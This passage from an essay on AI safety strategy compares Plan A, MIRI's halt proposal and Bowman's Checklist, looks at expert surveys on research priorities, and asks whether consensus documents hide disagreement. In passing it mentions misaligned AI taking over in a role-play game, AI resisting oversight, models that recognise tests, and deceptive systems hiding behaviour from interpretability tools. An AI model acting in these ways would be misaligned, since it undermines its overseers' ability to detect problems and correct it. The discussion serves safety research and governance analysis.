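The authors put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo revised his own estimate soon after publication and explained why on a Lawfare podcast. He also cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if countries adopt the plan. Combined with the 5–20% estimate, this implies about a 4–17% chance that countries adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe.

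The 15% figure is surprisingly low next to the team's estimate of a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040. Even if every catastrophe followed a breakdown, at least 70% of breakdowns would end without catastrophe. So by the team's own numbers, survival doesn't require a deal that lasts until 2040. Kokotajlo explains this by saying that the years before a breakdown would still leave people with better alignment research and a better understanding of the danger.

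The team has also run about 100 role-playing exercises. Around ten began with the two countries already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one that failed, the players restricted computing power without seeing what companies used it for. They made little progress on alignment, a new US administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Another ended with aligned AI and an American dictator who divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games are too few to show that any one condition is necessary, but the second failure is a counterexample to the claim that solving alignment is sufficient for a good outcome.

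### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson made the most detailed criticism of Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, countries hold back software but keep building computing power. If the deal collapses, they can restart the race with far more chips than they had before the deal. Davidson calculates from the team's figures that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

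| Deal collapses in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | A one-year explosion now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625-fold | About 14 hours |

The 2040 figure is probably too extreme, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available. Still, two weeks would leave governments very little time to react. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could start using them immediately.

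How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world is without Plan A. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But someone who puts the risk without Plan A at 10%, because they expect a chip shortage to prevent an explosion, could reasonably fear that Plan A would create the danger it is supposed to avert.

The plan would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's data centres. For that to work, countries have to detect cheating within days at most, destroy the cheater's chips quickly, and be willing to do it. Davidson worries most about willingness, because the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also deter countries from enforcing the deal. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Enforcers would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which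 by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could soon rebuild.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This has drawbacks too. With plenty of chips, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient models may reason in a form that people can't read. Better algorithms are also easier to steal than data centres. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start by letting software improve, because countries can build data centres later but will be very reluctant to demolish valuable ones.

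Davidson also worries that Plan A strengthens China. China would gain access to the best algorithms and have 20% of the world's computing power by 2040, compared with 35% for the United States. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. He still supports the plan's basic idea, and thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

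Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the software-first version was a very reasonable alternative and that he would be very happy with it. He still preferred his own, arguing that people can't uninvent an algorithm, that new kinds of AI design are more likely to break alignment techniques than larger copies of old designs are, and that spare computing power lets developers use safe methods that are ten times less efficient.

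On whether countries would be willing to destroy data centres, he said the heavy losses this would cause are deliberate, because they stop countries from threatening it over a tariff. Countries would do it only to prevent something worse. He accepted that they might hesitate if, say, a new US president restarted self-improving AI with a safety argument that other countries half believed. Even then, he thought the world would be better off than on its present course, because it would have had several more years to prepare. This is a good reply for someone who shares his view of the present course, but a weak one for the person who puts the default risk at 10%.

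The exchange also shows how easily a reader could take the wrong requirements from the story. The project's director would accept a version without growing computing power, so that growth isn't necessary for the plan's goal, even though it is one of the scenario's most prominent features and much of the deal exists to make it safe.

### Other critics

One critic objected that the AI Futures Project plan is only half a deal, because it details how to make computing power visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that this is intentional. The countries agree on transparency and then argue about each case, and he hopes they will develop a more formal process over time. That may be realistic, but it relies heavily on the regulators.

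A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagined how those regulators might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. The American agency's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they find signs that the technique makes models more deceptive, everyone has copied it. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress more than twofold, and trusted governments more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. Kokotajlo also fears that regulators will approve something dangerous. This is his top concern, and he thinks anyone sufficiently worried about it should support Plan S.

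The same commenter proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, including the machines that make the most advanced chips. If the agreement later failed, rebuilding the supply chain and retraining the best AI systems would take 10 to 20 years. The team replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much bigger advantage if nobody else was making progress. The commenter expected spies to find such a project, and its chips to wear out in about five years.

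Another commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, because somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then be useless. The team replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but that it was open to stricter measures if there was political will for them and people could limit the downsides. A third participant asked how secrecy would keep the deal stable if the Chinese and US governments both had the algorithm and could run it undetected.

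In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one. That weakness matters more for some parts of the scenario than for others. Much slower growth would leave the government unable to afford the enormous dividend, but it wouldn't stop inspectors from counting chips.

Kokotajlo also now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. China would have more reason to take the offer seriously, and the safeguards would already exist if a breakthrough came during the negotiations. An international deal would still be necessary, but it would no longer have to come first.

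The political obstacles remain large. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress, tension with China, and a Trump administration that had only just come round to the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo said it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### MIRI and the ability to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prefers something closer to Plan S. In May 2025, its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher published an agenda for AI governance research, organised around four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

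- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to restrict dangerous AI development, and at some point use them to stop it.
- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Governments regulate about as little as they do today.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

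Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios and consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but the first, which they favour. They still collect research questions for all four, so their agenda is partly a priority list. It also contains a requirement list for the first scenario, which needs technical, legal and institutional systems for restricting AI across borders.

Building the off switch is a separate step from calling a halt, which makes the switch easier to support. A government that sees only a 20% chance of ever needing a halt might still want to be able to call one. Suppose the switch takes three years to build, and clear evidence of danger will come one year before a catastrophe (both figures are invented). A government that waits for the evidence would finish the switch two years after the catastrophe. If it builds the switch early and never needs it, it will have wasted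 some money and created powers that a later government could abuse.

The halt itself is harder to defend, because it has to last until people can build superintelligence safely. Some supporters would use the time to increase human intelligence. One Plan A author, replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, thought a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years.

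Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he doesn't expect an agreement to survive that long. The precedents in Astral Codex Ten are mixed. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START and New START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons for a few decades. MIRI's supporters could reply that AI is different, since a government that believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens has a selfish reason not to cheat. Kokotajlo accepts that people who prefer Plan S might think he is too pessimistic about coordination. If he were convinced that countries can make stable deals lasting decades, he would see a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S.

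### Requirements that agree and conflict

The table compares these two plans with *The Checklist*, Bowman's list for a developer like Anthropic. An item is "necessary" if the plan fails without it, "helpful" if it improves the plan's chances, "absent" if it has no role in the plan, and "opposed" if the plan would prevent it. The plans don't use these categories, so some entries are inferences from how each plan works.

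| Requirement | *The Checklist* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can stop frontier development | Necessary (one company) | Necessary (US and China first) | Necessary (worldwide) |
| Good evidence about how dangerous a system is | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful |
| Model weights are safe from hostile states | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful |
| Inspectors can locate and monitor most AI chips | Absent | Necessary | Necessary |
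| The US and China have an agreement they can verify | Absent | Necessary | Necessary |
| A safety-minded company stays near the frontier | Necessary | Absent | Opposed |
| AI systems do much of the alignment research | Necessary | Necessary | Opposed |
| Companies publish frontier training methods | Absent | Necessary or helpful (the authors differ) | Opposed |
| Computing power keeps growing | Helpful | Helpful | Opposed |
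| An agreement lasts for several decades | Absent | Absent | Necessary |

Only the ability to stop is necessary in all three plans, but the plans differ on who must have it. A company that can pause its own training meets Bowman's requirement but not MIRI's, because its competitors can continue theirs.

None of the plans conflicts with better evidence or stronger security, so people who disagree about strategy can support both. Chip monitoring and a verifiable agreement are like R1 in the tree. Both government-led plans need them, but *The Checklist* can succeed or fail without them. This is a good reason to build prototypes of the monitoring equipment now, as Kokotajlo recommends to people who understand hardware.

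A funder has to be more careful with items that one plan needs and another opposes. Suppose work on R2 in the tree raises its probability by 0.1 but lowers R3's by 0.1. The chance of success rises from 0.29 to 0.30, rather than to 0.325. If work on R3 harms R2 by the same amount, the chance of success doesn't rise at all. For instance, a donor who paid for both frontier research at a careful company and a campaign to halt such research might achieve very little, even if each grant did exactly what its supporters promised.

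### Whether small teams see necessity more clearly

Small teams make it easier to find out why an item is on their lists. Davidson could take the AI Futures Project's estimates of chip growth and work out how they would affect a broken deal. Kokotajlo could say what would make him prefer Plan S. A critic can't test the reasoning behind a research topic that a hundred people agreed was worth studying in the same way, because the list doesn't include a claim about what happens without it.

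The small team may still have identified the wrong requirements. Its six members agreed on a whole scenario but disagreed about whether one of the scenario's four principles, total research transparency, was necessary. Kokotajlo considered it essential, while some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. After publication, Kokotajlo accepted that growth in computing power was optional and that the deal with China shouldn't come first. He learned at least some of this from outsiders. The team's main advantage is therefore that it states its claims precisely enough for other people to correct them.

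Each list also depends on a particular view of the future. Bowman plans for one company and expects transformative AI this decade. MIRI thinks alignment is so hard that the work has to wait, while Kokotajlo thinks that a decade of slower progress, with help from expert-level AI, might be enough. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 has much less reason to accept any of the three lists, even if the reasoning in each is sound.

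Some of these assumptions are hard to vary separately because they are related. Critics of Plan A often say that a small secret project could reach superintelligence in a couple of years. Kokotajlo points out that if so, the largest companies, with far more chips, could probably get there in months. Assuming that a small project could succeed this quickly therefore makes a deal harder to enforce, but it also makes having no deal more dangerous.

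Plan A's focus on two countries causes a problem within the plan. Scott Alexander thinks other countries don't need to be included at first, because none of them can do much with AI. But the plan is supposed to help them catch up, and Davidson asks what would happen if Europe did. Some of Europe's data centres would probably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States couldn't stop a European intelligence explosion without China's help. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States couldn't stop them. So if the third principle succeeds, it undermines the threat that the fourth depends on.

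## Whether consensus wording hides disagreement about priorities

Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagree about research transparency, and anyone can find that out from their interviews. The hundred or so contributors to a compendium rarely explain themselves in public, so readers have to rely on the text. The argument that such a text hides disagreement about priorities has three premises and a conclusion:

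1. The contributors disagree about which work is most necessary.
2. The inclusion rule keeps the items that most of them can accept.
3. The text doesn't put these items in order or record any dissent.
4. Therefore, a reader can't recover the disagreement from the text.

Nobody has to intend this. A text hides a disagreement if it would read the same whether or not the disagreement existed.

### How much experts disagree

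Staff from both MIRI and OpenAI contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which suggests that the first premise is true. But people with opposite strategies could rank research topics in the same order, and neither Singapore edition reports how its contributors would rank them. Surveys of other experts provide better evidence.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers to rate areas of technical research. The team invited 515 people, many of whom had written well-known papers on the topics, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The questionnaire listed 105 areas in 20 categories. It drew heavily on the survey by Anwar and colleagues and, like both Singapore editions, left out policy research, so it covers many of the same topics as the compendia.

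Each expert chose the categories they knew and rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

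After dropping 29 areas with too few ratings, O'Brien and colleagues ranked the other 76 by multiplying their average ratings for importance and tractability. They also published the variance of the ratings for the areas with the most and least agreement. On a five-point scale, the variance is 0 if everyone gives the same rating, 2 if people answer at random, and about 4 if half of them choose 1 and half choose 5. The table shows the five areas with the most agreement and four of the ten with the least. The last column averages the variances for importance and tractability.

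| Research area | Raters | Average importance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting capabilities that earlier tests missed | 16 | 4.38 | 0.29 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 6–7 | 4.57 | 0.34 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 4.14 | 0.45 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.47 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 6–7 | 3.57 | 1.93 |
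| Data centre security | 7 | 4.14 | 2.21 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside a model | 6–7 | 3.43 | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 2.80 |

The ratings in the last three rows are more spread out than random answers would be. For verifiable architectures, it is even possible to work out roughly who thought what. Only two sets of 12 ratings have an average of 3.92 and the published importance variance of 2.63:

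- eight 5s, three 2s and a 1
- seven 5s, two 4s, a 2 and two 1s

So at least seven of the 12 experts strongly agreed that the area was important, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. A priority list that included the area would reflect the average opinion quite well, but it wouldn't show readers that the experts had split into two camps.

O'Brien and colleagues observe that experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and least about building safety mechanisms. Strategy teams treat some of the disputed areas as requirements. *The Checklist* depends on keeping model weights safe from hostile states, which takes secure data centres, and *AI 2040* depends on equipment for monitoring chips. A compendium could include both subjects without revealing that specialists disagree about their value.

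The survey could overstate disagreement because each ranked area had between 3 and 16 ratings per question, and the most extreme variances among 76 small samples will be partly due to chance. It could also hide disagreement because the experts mostly rated their own specialities. Their ratings can show that interpretability researchers disagree about a method, but they reveal little about whether those researchers think evaluation matters more than interpretability. The survey would mostly miss disagreements like the one between Ana, Ben and Chen, who each thought a different subject was essential.

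The experts did agree that there is useful work to do. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. An unordered list can express this kind of agreement well.

The order of a list also depends on what the items are ranked by. "Access control and interface hardening", which covers securing access to a model, ties for third place on importance with an average of 4.75, but its tractability is only 2.75, so it comes 44th in the combined ranking. A 2026 paper on AI security, co-written by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND and informed by more than 20 experts, likewise has separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. According to Irregular's summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective priorities are shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response practices, while the most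 important ones tend to require deep technical research or action by governments and large institutions. Someone who calls an item a "priority" could mean that it is important or that it is cost-effective, so two people can use the word for the same item and still disagree about what to fund. People who agree on the facts may also disagree about whether an item is a priority.

### Disagreement about risks

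*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger and newer study, covers risks instead of research. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons after each round and can then change their own answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of risk over five years, and each picked the three that worried them most.

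The experts most often put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been on about 12.5% of the lists, so the experts agreed to some extent. But nearly three quarters of them left out the most popular risk.

Averages can also hide differences in the severity ratings. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (pressure on developers or countries to race) both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

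Individual experts disagreed more than these averages suggest, particularly about catastrophes. In an extreme, invented example, one expert is certain that harm will be at level 3, and another thinks levels 1 and 5 are equally likely. Both have an average of 3, but the first sees no chance of catastrophe (level 5) and the second sees a 50% chance. They would probably recommend very different policies.

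The experts had read each other's reasons by the final round, so a lack of communication doesn't fully explain their remaining disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk as mostly empirical, so better evidence could reduce it, while disagreement about who should be responsible for dealing with a risk is mostly about values, which more data wouldn't settle.

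But a ranking of risks can differ from a ranking of research. The survey had no questions about which countermeasures would work or how much they would cost. An expert who worries most about cyberattacks may still want to fund something else, perhaps because ordinary security companies are already working to prevent them.

Some evidence about strategy comes from a much smaller poll, in which the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked 14 researchers to respond to statements on a scale from −5 to +5. They disagreed most about whether, at the margin, AI work on "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The standard deviation was 3.2, about what random answers would produce. They also disagreed about whether deceptive AI systems could hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools (standard deviation 2.6). However,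 a commenter counted about half of the panel as focusing mainly on suffering or non-human welfare, and CaML accepted that the panel was skewed, so the poll is evidence that these disputes exist but not of how common each view is.

People who work in the field may already know about such disputes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers accurately predicted their community's overall views on which technical directions are promising. A minister or a new student would probably do worse, and compendia are largely written for such readers. Consensus wording can therefore hide a disagreement from the people who most need to know about it, even if every specialist is aware of it.

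The first premise is well supported if it means that experts disagree about what is important. The evidence on whether they disagree about what is *necessary* is mostly indirect, because none of these surveys included a question about whether success depends on a given item. It comes from comparing plans such as *The Checklist*, *AI 2040* and MIRI's proposed halt, which have different requirements.

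### What an acceptance rule keeps

An example with 100 people and four items shows what different inclusion rules do to a disagreement.

| People | First choice | Items they approve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | A, D |
| 35 | B | B, C, D |
| 25 | C | A, B, C, D |

A has 65 approvals, B and C have 60 each, and D has 100. If an item needs 80% approval, only D gets into the text, even though it is nobody's first choice. If the group lists everything that anyone proposed, all four items get in. Either way, a reader couldn't tell that A has the most first-choice support, or that 35 people don't approve of it.

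Groups without this disagreement could produce the same texts. If 100 people all put D first and approved nothing else, the 80% rule would again leave only D. If 100 people thought all four items were equally good, they would publish the same unordered list. A funder can't tell from the text alone which group wrote it.

This isn't necessarily a reason to reject D. If D is everyone's second choice, it would beat A in a vote by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35, and C by 75 to 25. In that case, the 80% rule selects the best compromise, and funding A instead would disappoint more people, even though A is the most popular first choice.

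The compromise fails if the items are requirements. If each person thinks a safe outcome is impossible without their first choice, a programme that funds only D would have unanimous approval, but all 100 people would expect it to fail. The percentages are the same in both cases because an approval vote doesn't measure whether a second choice is almost as good as a first choice or no substitute for it.

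The second premise fits the real documents only loosely. The Singapore texts contain dozens of research topics, so their drafters clearly didn't cut them down to one or two items everybody liked. A topic apparently stayed unless it met serious resistance, which gives results closer to the unordered list and mostly removes information about who wanted what. The survey by Anwar and colleagues is more like the 80% rule in one respect, because it favors "relatively undisputed" challenges and so leaves out some disputed ones.

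Contributors can also accept an item because they understand it differently. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that researchers call "alignment":

| Ideal | An aligned system is one that |
|---|---|
| Task reliability | does what its developers or users want |
| Social judiciousness | doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society |
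| Takeover avoidance | doesn't pursue undesirable goals in the real world |

According to Jha and colleagues, work that serves one of these ideals can harm another. Reducing a language model's "hallucinations", or invented facts, makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But someone who fears a takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and therefore more dangerous without specific countermeasures. All three kinds of researcher could endorse a statement calling for more alignment research and then oppose each other's grant applications.

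Jha and colleagues argue from examples, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur, and many projects probably serve all three ideals. Still, their point applies to Song and colleagues' glossary. Its definition of alignment mentions behaviour, goals and values, so someone who cares only about behaviour and someone who cares mainly about goals can both accept it. Song and colleagues don't say which of their recommendations would change under another definition.

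### Order and dissent in the texts

The third premise is true of only some compendia. O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey partly because none of the existing overviews tried to rank research directions explicitly. Those overviews include the survey by Anwar and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

A text's wording can show its priorities, but the 2025 Singapore Consensus uses strong words for almost everything. In the chapter on risk assessment, Song and colleagues call tests for harmful behaviour "central to risk assessments", assessing and forecasting the effects on society "one of the most central goals", and measuring risk more precisely "an important open area". These descriptions may all be true, but they give little help to a reader with money for only one of the three. Song and colleagues also don't mention any point on which the contributors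 failed to agree.

The 2026 edition is less open to this criticism. Its writers name three kinds of research as critical after the events of the past year:

- preventing growing misuse and making society more resilient to it
- making open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, safer as they approach the frontier
- developing evaluations, alignment methods and controls for AI that resists oversight

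The lists of urgent directions are an improvement for a policymaker responsible for one of the seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse or child safety. They are less useful for choosing between areas, because they refer readers to 12 of the main text's 13 numbered sections, all except the one on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The lists do narrow the options within each section, but someone who funded every urgent direction would still be funding some work from almost every section.

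The section on testing AI models comes up under five of the seven areas. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that experts agree most about evaluation. The repetition could also mean that evaluation is useful against many risks, so it isn't evidence that the writers avoided harder subjects.

The third critical priority includes both alignment and control. Control research tries to prevent harm even if alignment has failed. People who think control will fail against very capable systems can support this priority for its alignment work, and people who think alignment is too difficult can support it for its control work. The 2026 edition doesn't report how many contributors hold either view, or how they would divide a budget between alignment and control.

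The International AI Safety Report is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. In the foreword to its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Yoshua Bengio writes that experts agree about some things but disagree about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and that the team aimed to address this "with intellectual honesty". Several section headings are open questions, including whether better algorithms will lead to rapid advances and whether fairness in general-purpose AI is achievable. A page near the end is headed "Differing views".

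So a consensus process can produce a text that reports disagreement. It probably helped that the team was describing the state of the science. If experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, people on both sides can accept "experts disagree" as an accurate finding. Interpretability researchers would be much less likely to accept a statement that half of the contributors think interpretability is a waste of money.

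The Report mostly covers disagreement about facts. Its rules bar it from recommending policies, so it can't contain a dispute about which policy should come first. Readers can often infer part of that dispute, since someone who expects rapid progress will usually want to prepare sooner. But two people with the same forecasts may still disagree about whether to halt development, try to contain AI systems or rely on AI to do alignment research.

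| Document | How it orders items | How it shows disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational-challenges survey, 2024 | By subject; readers can take the challenges in any order | Two authors published stronger opinions in a separate post |
| Interim edition of the Report, 2024 | By subject | Discusses expert disagreement and has a page of differing views |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | By stage of development | Notes that authors define terms differently |
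| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | By subject | Describes where experts disagree about the evidence |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Three critical priorities, then urgent directions by policy area | Records no dissent about the priorities |

The conclusion therefore holds best for the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The 2026 edition shows what its writers consider urgent but not who disagrees. The Report describes many disagreements about evidence, but readers can only guess from these where people disagree about priorities.

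### Agreeing on actions without agreeing on reasons

Hiding a disagreement is sometimes good. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people who disagree about fundamental principles agree on a particular result. People may support a law that protects endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine. If they had to agree on the reason first, they might never pass the law. Sunstein argued that judges, similarly, often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on a general theory.

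Such agreements save time and let people with very different beliefs work together without anyone admitting defeat. They also make it easier for people to change their minds later, because nobody has committed to a grand theory. Sunstein didn't think they were always good, because people can agree on an unjust result, and sometimes only a deeper argument will reveal the injustice.

The Singapore Consensus partly tries to find agreements of this kind. Song and colleagues look for "areas of mutual interest", where rivals would benefit from sharing research, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. One AI company might share a method for testing biological risks because it fears a pandemic, and another because it fears regulation after somebody else's accident. A government might want the same method because it distrusts both companies. All three could use the method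 without first settling their differences.

This defence works best when people agree on a specific action, such as "Publish this test by June", because they will know whether they have done it. But many items in the compendia are broad topics, such as better evaluations. Sunstein noted that people can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases. This is the reverse of agreeing on a result for different reasons, and it postpones the argument until someone has to act.

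People can agree on a specific action for different reasons and then disagree about what to do with the result. Suppose Dana wants to halt AI development and Eli wants to release a new model soon. They agree to pay for a test of whether the model is trying to deceive its developers, and the result is inconclusive. Dana thinks nobody should release a model without positive evidence that it is safe, but Eli thinks the company should release it unless there is positive evidence of danger. A policymaker who saw only their joint statement in favour of testing would have no warning of this disagreement.

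The reasons also matter when money is limited. Dana and Eli may agree to spend the first $10 million on tests but disagree about the next $90 million, which Dana would spend on verifying an international halt and Eli on safeguards for the released model. Their agreement still lets them start on the tests, but a funder would be wrong to infer from it that they would divide the full $100 million the same way.

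An unstated disagreement about priorities may never matter if the next step is to share a method that everyone can use. It can do harm when somebody has to choose between projects, decide when the work is finished, or respond to an ambiguous result, because they will need to know the reasons behind the priorities.

### Evidence from climate science

Climate science is a useful comparison because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published consensus assessments since 1990, and people can now compare some of its projections with what happened. The best-known criticism concerns its 2007 projection that seas would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. These figures left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists didn't understand well enough to model.

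Later that year, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in a *Science* article, "The Limits of Consensus", that the search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Establishing a consensus had been valuable when many people doubted that climate change was real, but policymakers also needed to know about possibilities that a consensus might leave out or play down. Scientists had become less sure about the ice since the IPCC's 2001 report, yet a casual reader in 2007 could have concluded that the worst case had become less bad, because the top of the 2001 range had been higher, at 0.88 metres.

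Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents to find out why the 2007 assessment had no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. In a 2012 article, they attributed the omission partly to new observations that had undermined the old view, and partly to how the IPCC had selected its authors and organised them into writing groups. This supports the idea that procedure matters, since the same scientists, arranged differently, might have produced an estimate.

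In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer looked at a wider set of climate predictions and concluded that scientists had tended to underestimate several important changes. For example, satellites measured sea level rising about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's central projection was less than 2. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggested that scientists value restraint and objectivity, and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

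One reply to this evidence is that in 2007 the IPCC stated what it had left out alongside the figures and warned that larger values were possible. Readers who quoted only the range were partly to blame, though it was predictable that many would, because a number is much easier to use than a warning.

The errors have also gone in both directions. The 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC retracted the claim in 2010. From 1998 to 2012, the planet's surface warmed more slowly than in 111 of the 114 model runs that the IPCC examined for its 2013 assessment. Fifteen years is a short period for a climate trend, but the sea-level data that Brysse and colleagues used covers only 14 years.

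A third reply is that consensus drafting may not have caused the underestimates. If scientists are cautious because of the values they share, they would also be cautious when writing alone, and the underestimates would be evidence about scientists in general. The study of the Antarctic projection is better evidence about the effect of consensus drafting, but it covers only one case.

The IPCC has also shown that a large assessment can improve in response to such criticism. Its 2013 report included an estimate for rapid ice loss, and the top of its likely range for end-of-century sea level rise went up to 0.82 metres. In 2021, it added that a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out if emissions were very high, though it had low confidence in that figure. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and they accepted this sentence, so even a strict approval process doesn't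 always remove an alarming possibility.

It is doubtful whether AI safety has the same bias. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible within months or years, which is far from the least dramatic conclusion it could have reached. People who join AI safety projects are also likely to be more worried than other experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this about its own participants, and adds that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. A consensus among worried people could overstate the danger.

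When IPCC authors couldn't agree on one quantity, they left the number out, and many readers treated the remaining range as complete. The corresponding omission in a compendium would be the probability that an accepted set of research projects will be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A government deciding whether to let AI development continue would learn much more from that probability than from the list of projects.

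## How the lists compare with what happened by late 2026

A list of projects can't give us that probability, but by December 2026 we can check whether the earlier lists included the problems that then arose, and who was expected to deal with them.

### Choosing the events

Picking events in hindsight can make any list look wise or foolish, so the choice needs a rule. The first six rows of the table below are developments that the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes as new or much worse since the 2025 edition. The last two are decisions that AI companies made in autumn 2026, after that text came out.

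The rule favours the 2025 Singapore text, because some of the same people decided what was important both times and because that text came out more than half a year after the other two. The autumn decisions favour *The Checklist*, which Bowman wrote with Anthropic in mind. No list can score points for a danger that hasn't arrived yet, even if that danger turns out to be the worst one.

"Specific" means the authors describe the development itself and ask for work on it. "Related" means they cover a neighbouring problem or a remedy that would help. "Passing" means a sentence or two.

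| Development | Survey, September 2024 | *The Checklist*, September 2024 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing misuse | Specific | Specific | Specific | Anthropic, for its own models |
| AI agents in wide use | Specific | Related | Specific | Anthropic, for its own models |
| Models that recognise tests | Related | Specific | Passing | Anthropic |
| Psychological harm to users | Passing | Absent | Passing | Nobody in particular |
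| Open-weight models near the frontier | Specific | Absent | Specific | Nobody in particular |
| AI systems overseeing other AI | Specific | Related | Related | Anthropic |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Related | Related | Related | Independent organisations |
| A developer delays a training run | Related | Specific | Absent | Anthropic |

Every actor in the last column comes from *The Checklist*. The other two documents mostly address researchers in general.

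The January 2025 International AI Safety Report isn't in the table because it lists no work and makes no recommendations, but it did cover some of the same topics. Song and colleagues took from it a list of abilities that could help AI undermine human control, including evading oversight. They also used its "evidence dilemma", in which people who act early on a new risk may waste their effort, while people who wait for clear evidence may be unprepared.

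The survey touches on all eight developments and *The Checklist* on six. But the survey has 214 research questions and *The Checklist* has 25 goals, and a longer list will match more events by chance. The survey matches one development for about every 27 questions, compared with one for about every four goals in *The Checklist*. This comparison is crude, because a goal that matches no development yet may still matter, and several of Bowman's goals are for more powerful systems.

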